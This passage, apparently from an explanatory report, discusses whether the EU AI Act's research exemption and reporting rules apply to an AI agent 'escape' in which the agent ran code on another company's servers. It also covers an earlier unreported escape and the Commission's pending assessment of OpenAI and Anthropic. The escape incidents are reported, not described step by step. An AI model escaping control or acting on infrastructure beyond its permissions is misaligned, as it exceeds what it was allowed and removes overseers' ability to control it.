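The EU AI Act's research exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". But *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that this means a temporary trial with human participants and official approval, which does not describe an escape well. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks Article 2(8) probably puts the attack outside the Act's reporting rules. Yet according to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier escape, in May.

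On the wording, Scannell seems to have the better case about the tests themselves. The official's reading makes more sense as policy, because research is usually exempted on the grounds that it stays in the laboratory, and that no longer holds when an agent is running code on another company's servers.

The matter was still open on 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the two companies' replies. The Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of their yearly sales if it finds that they broke the rules. The online shop can't use the exemption in any case, because its agent is already answering real customers.
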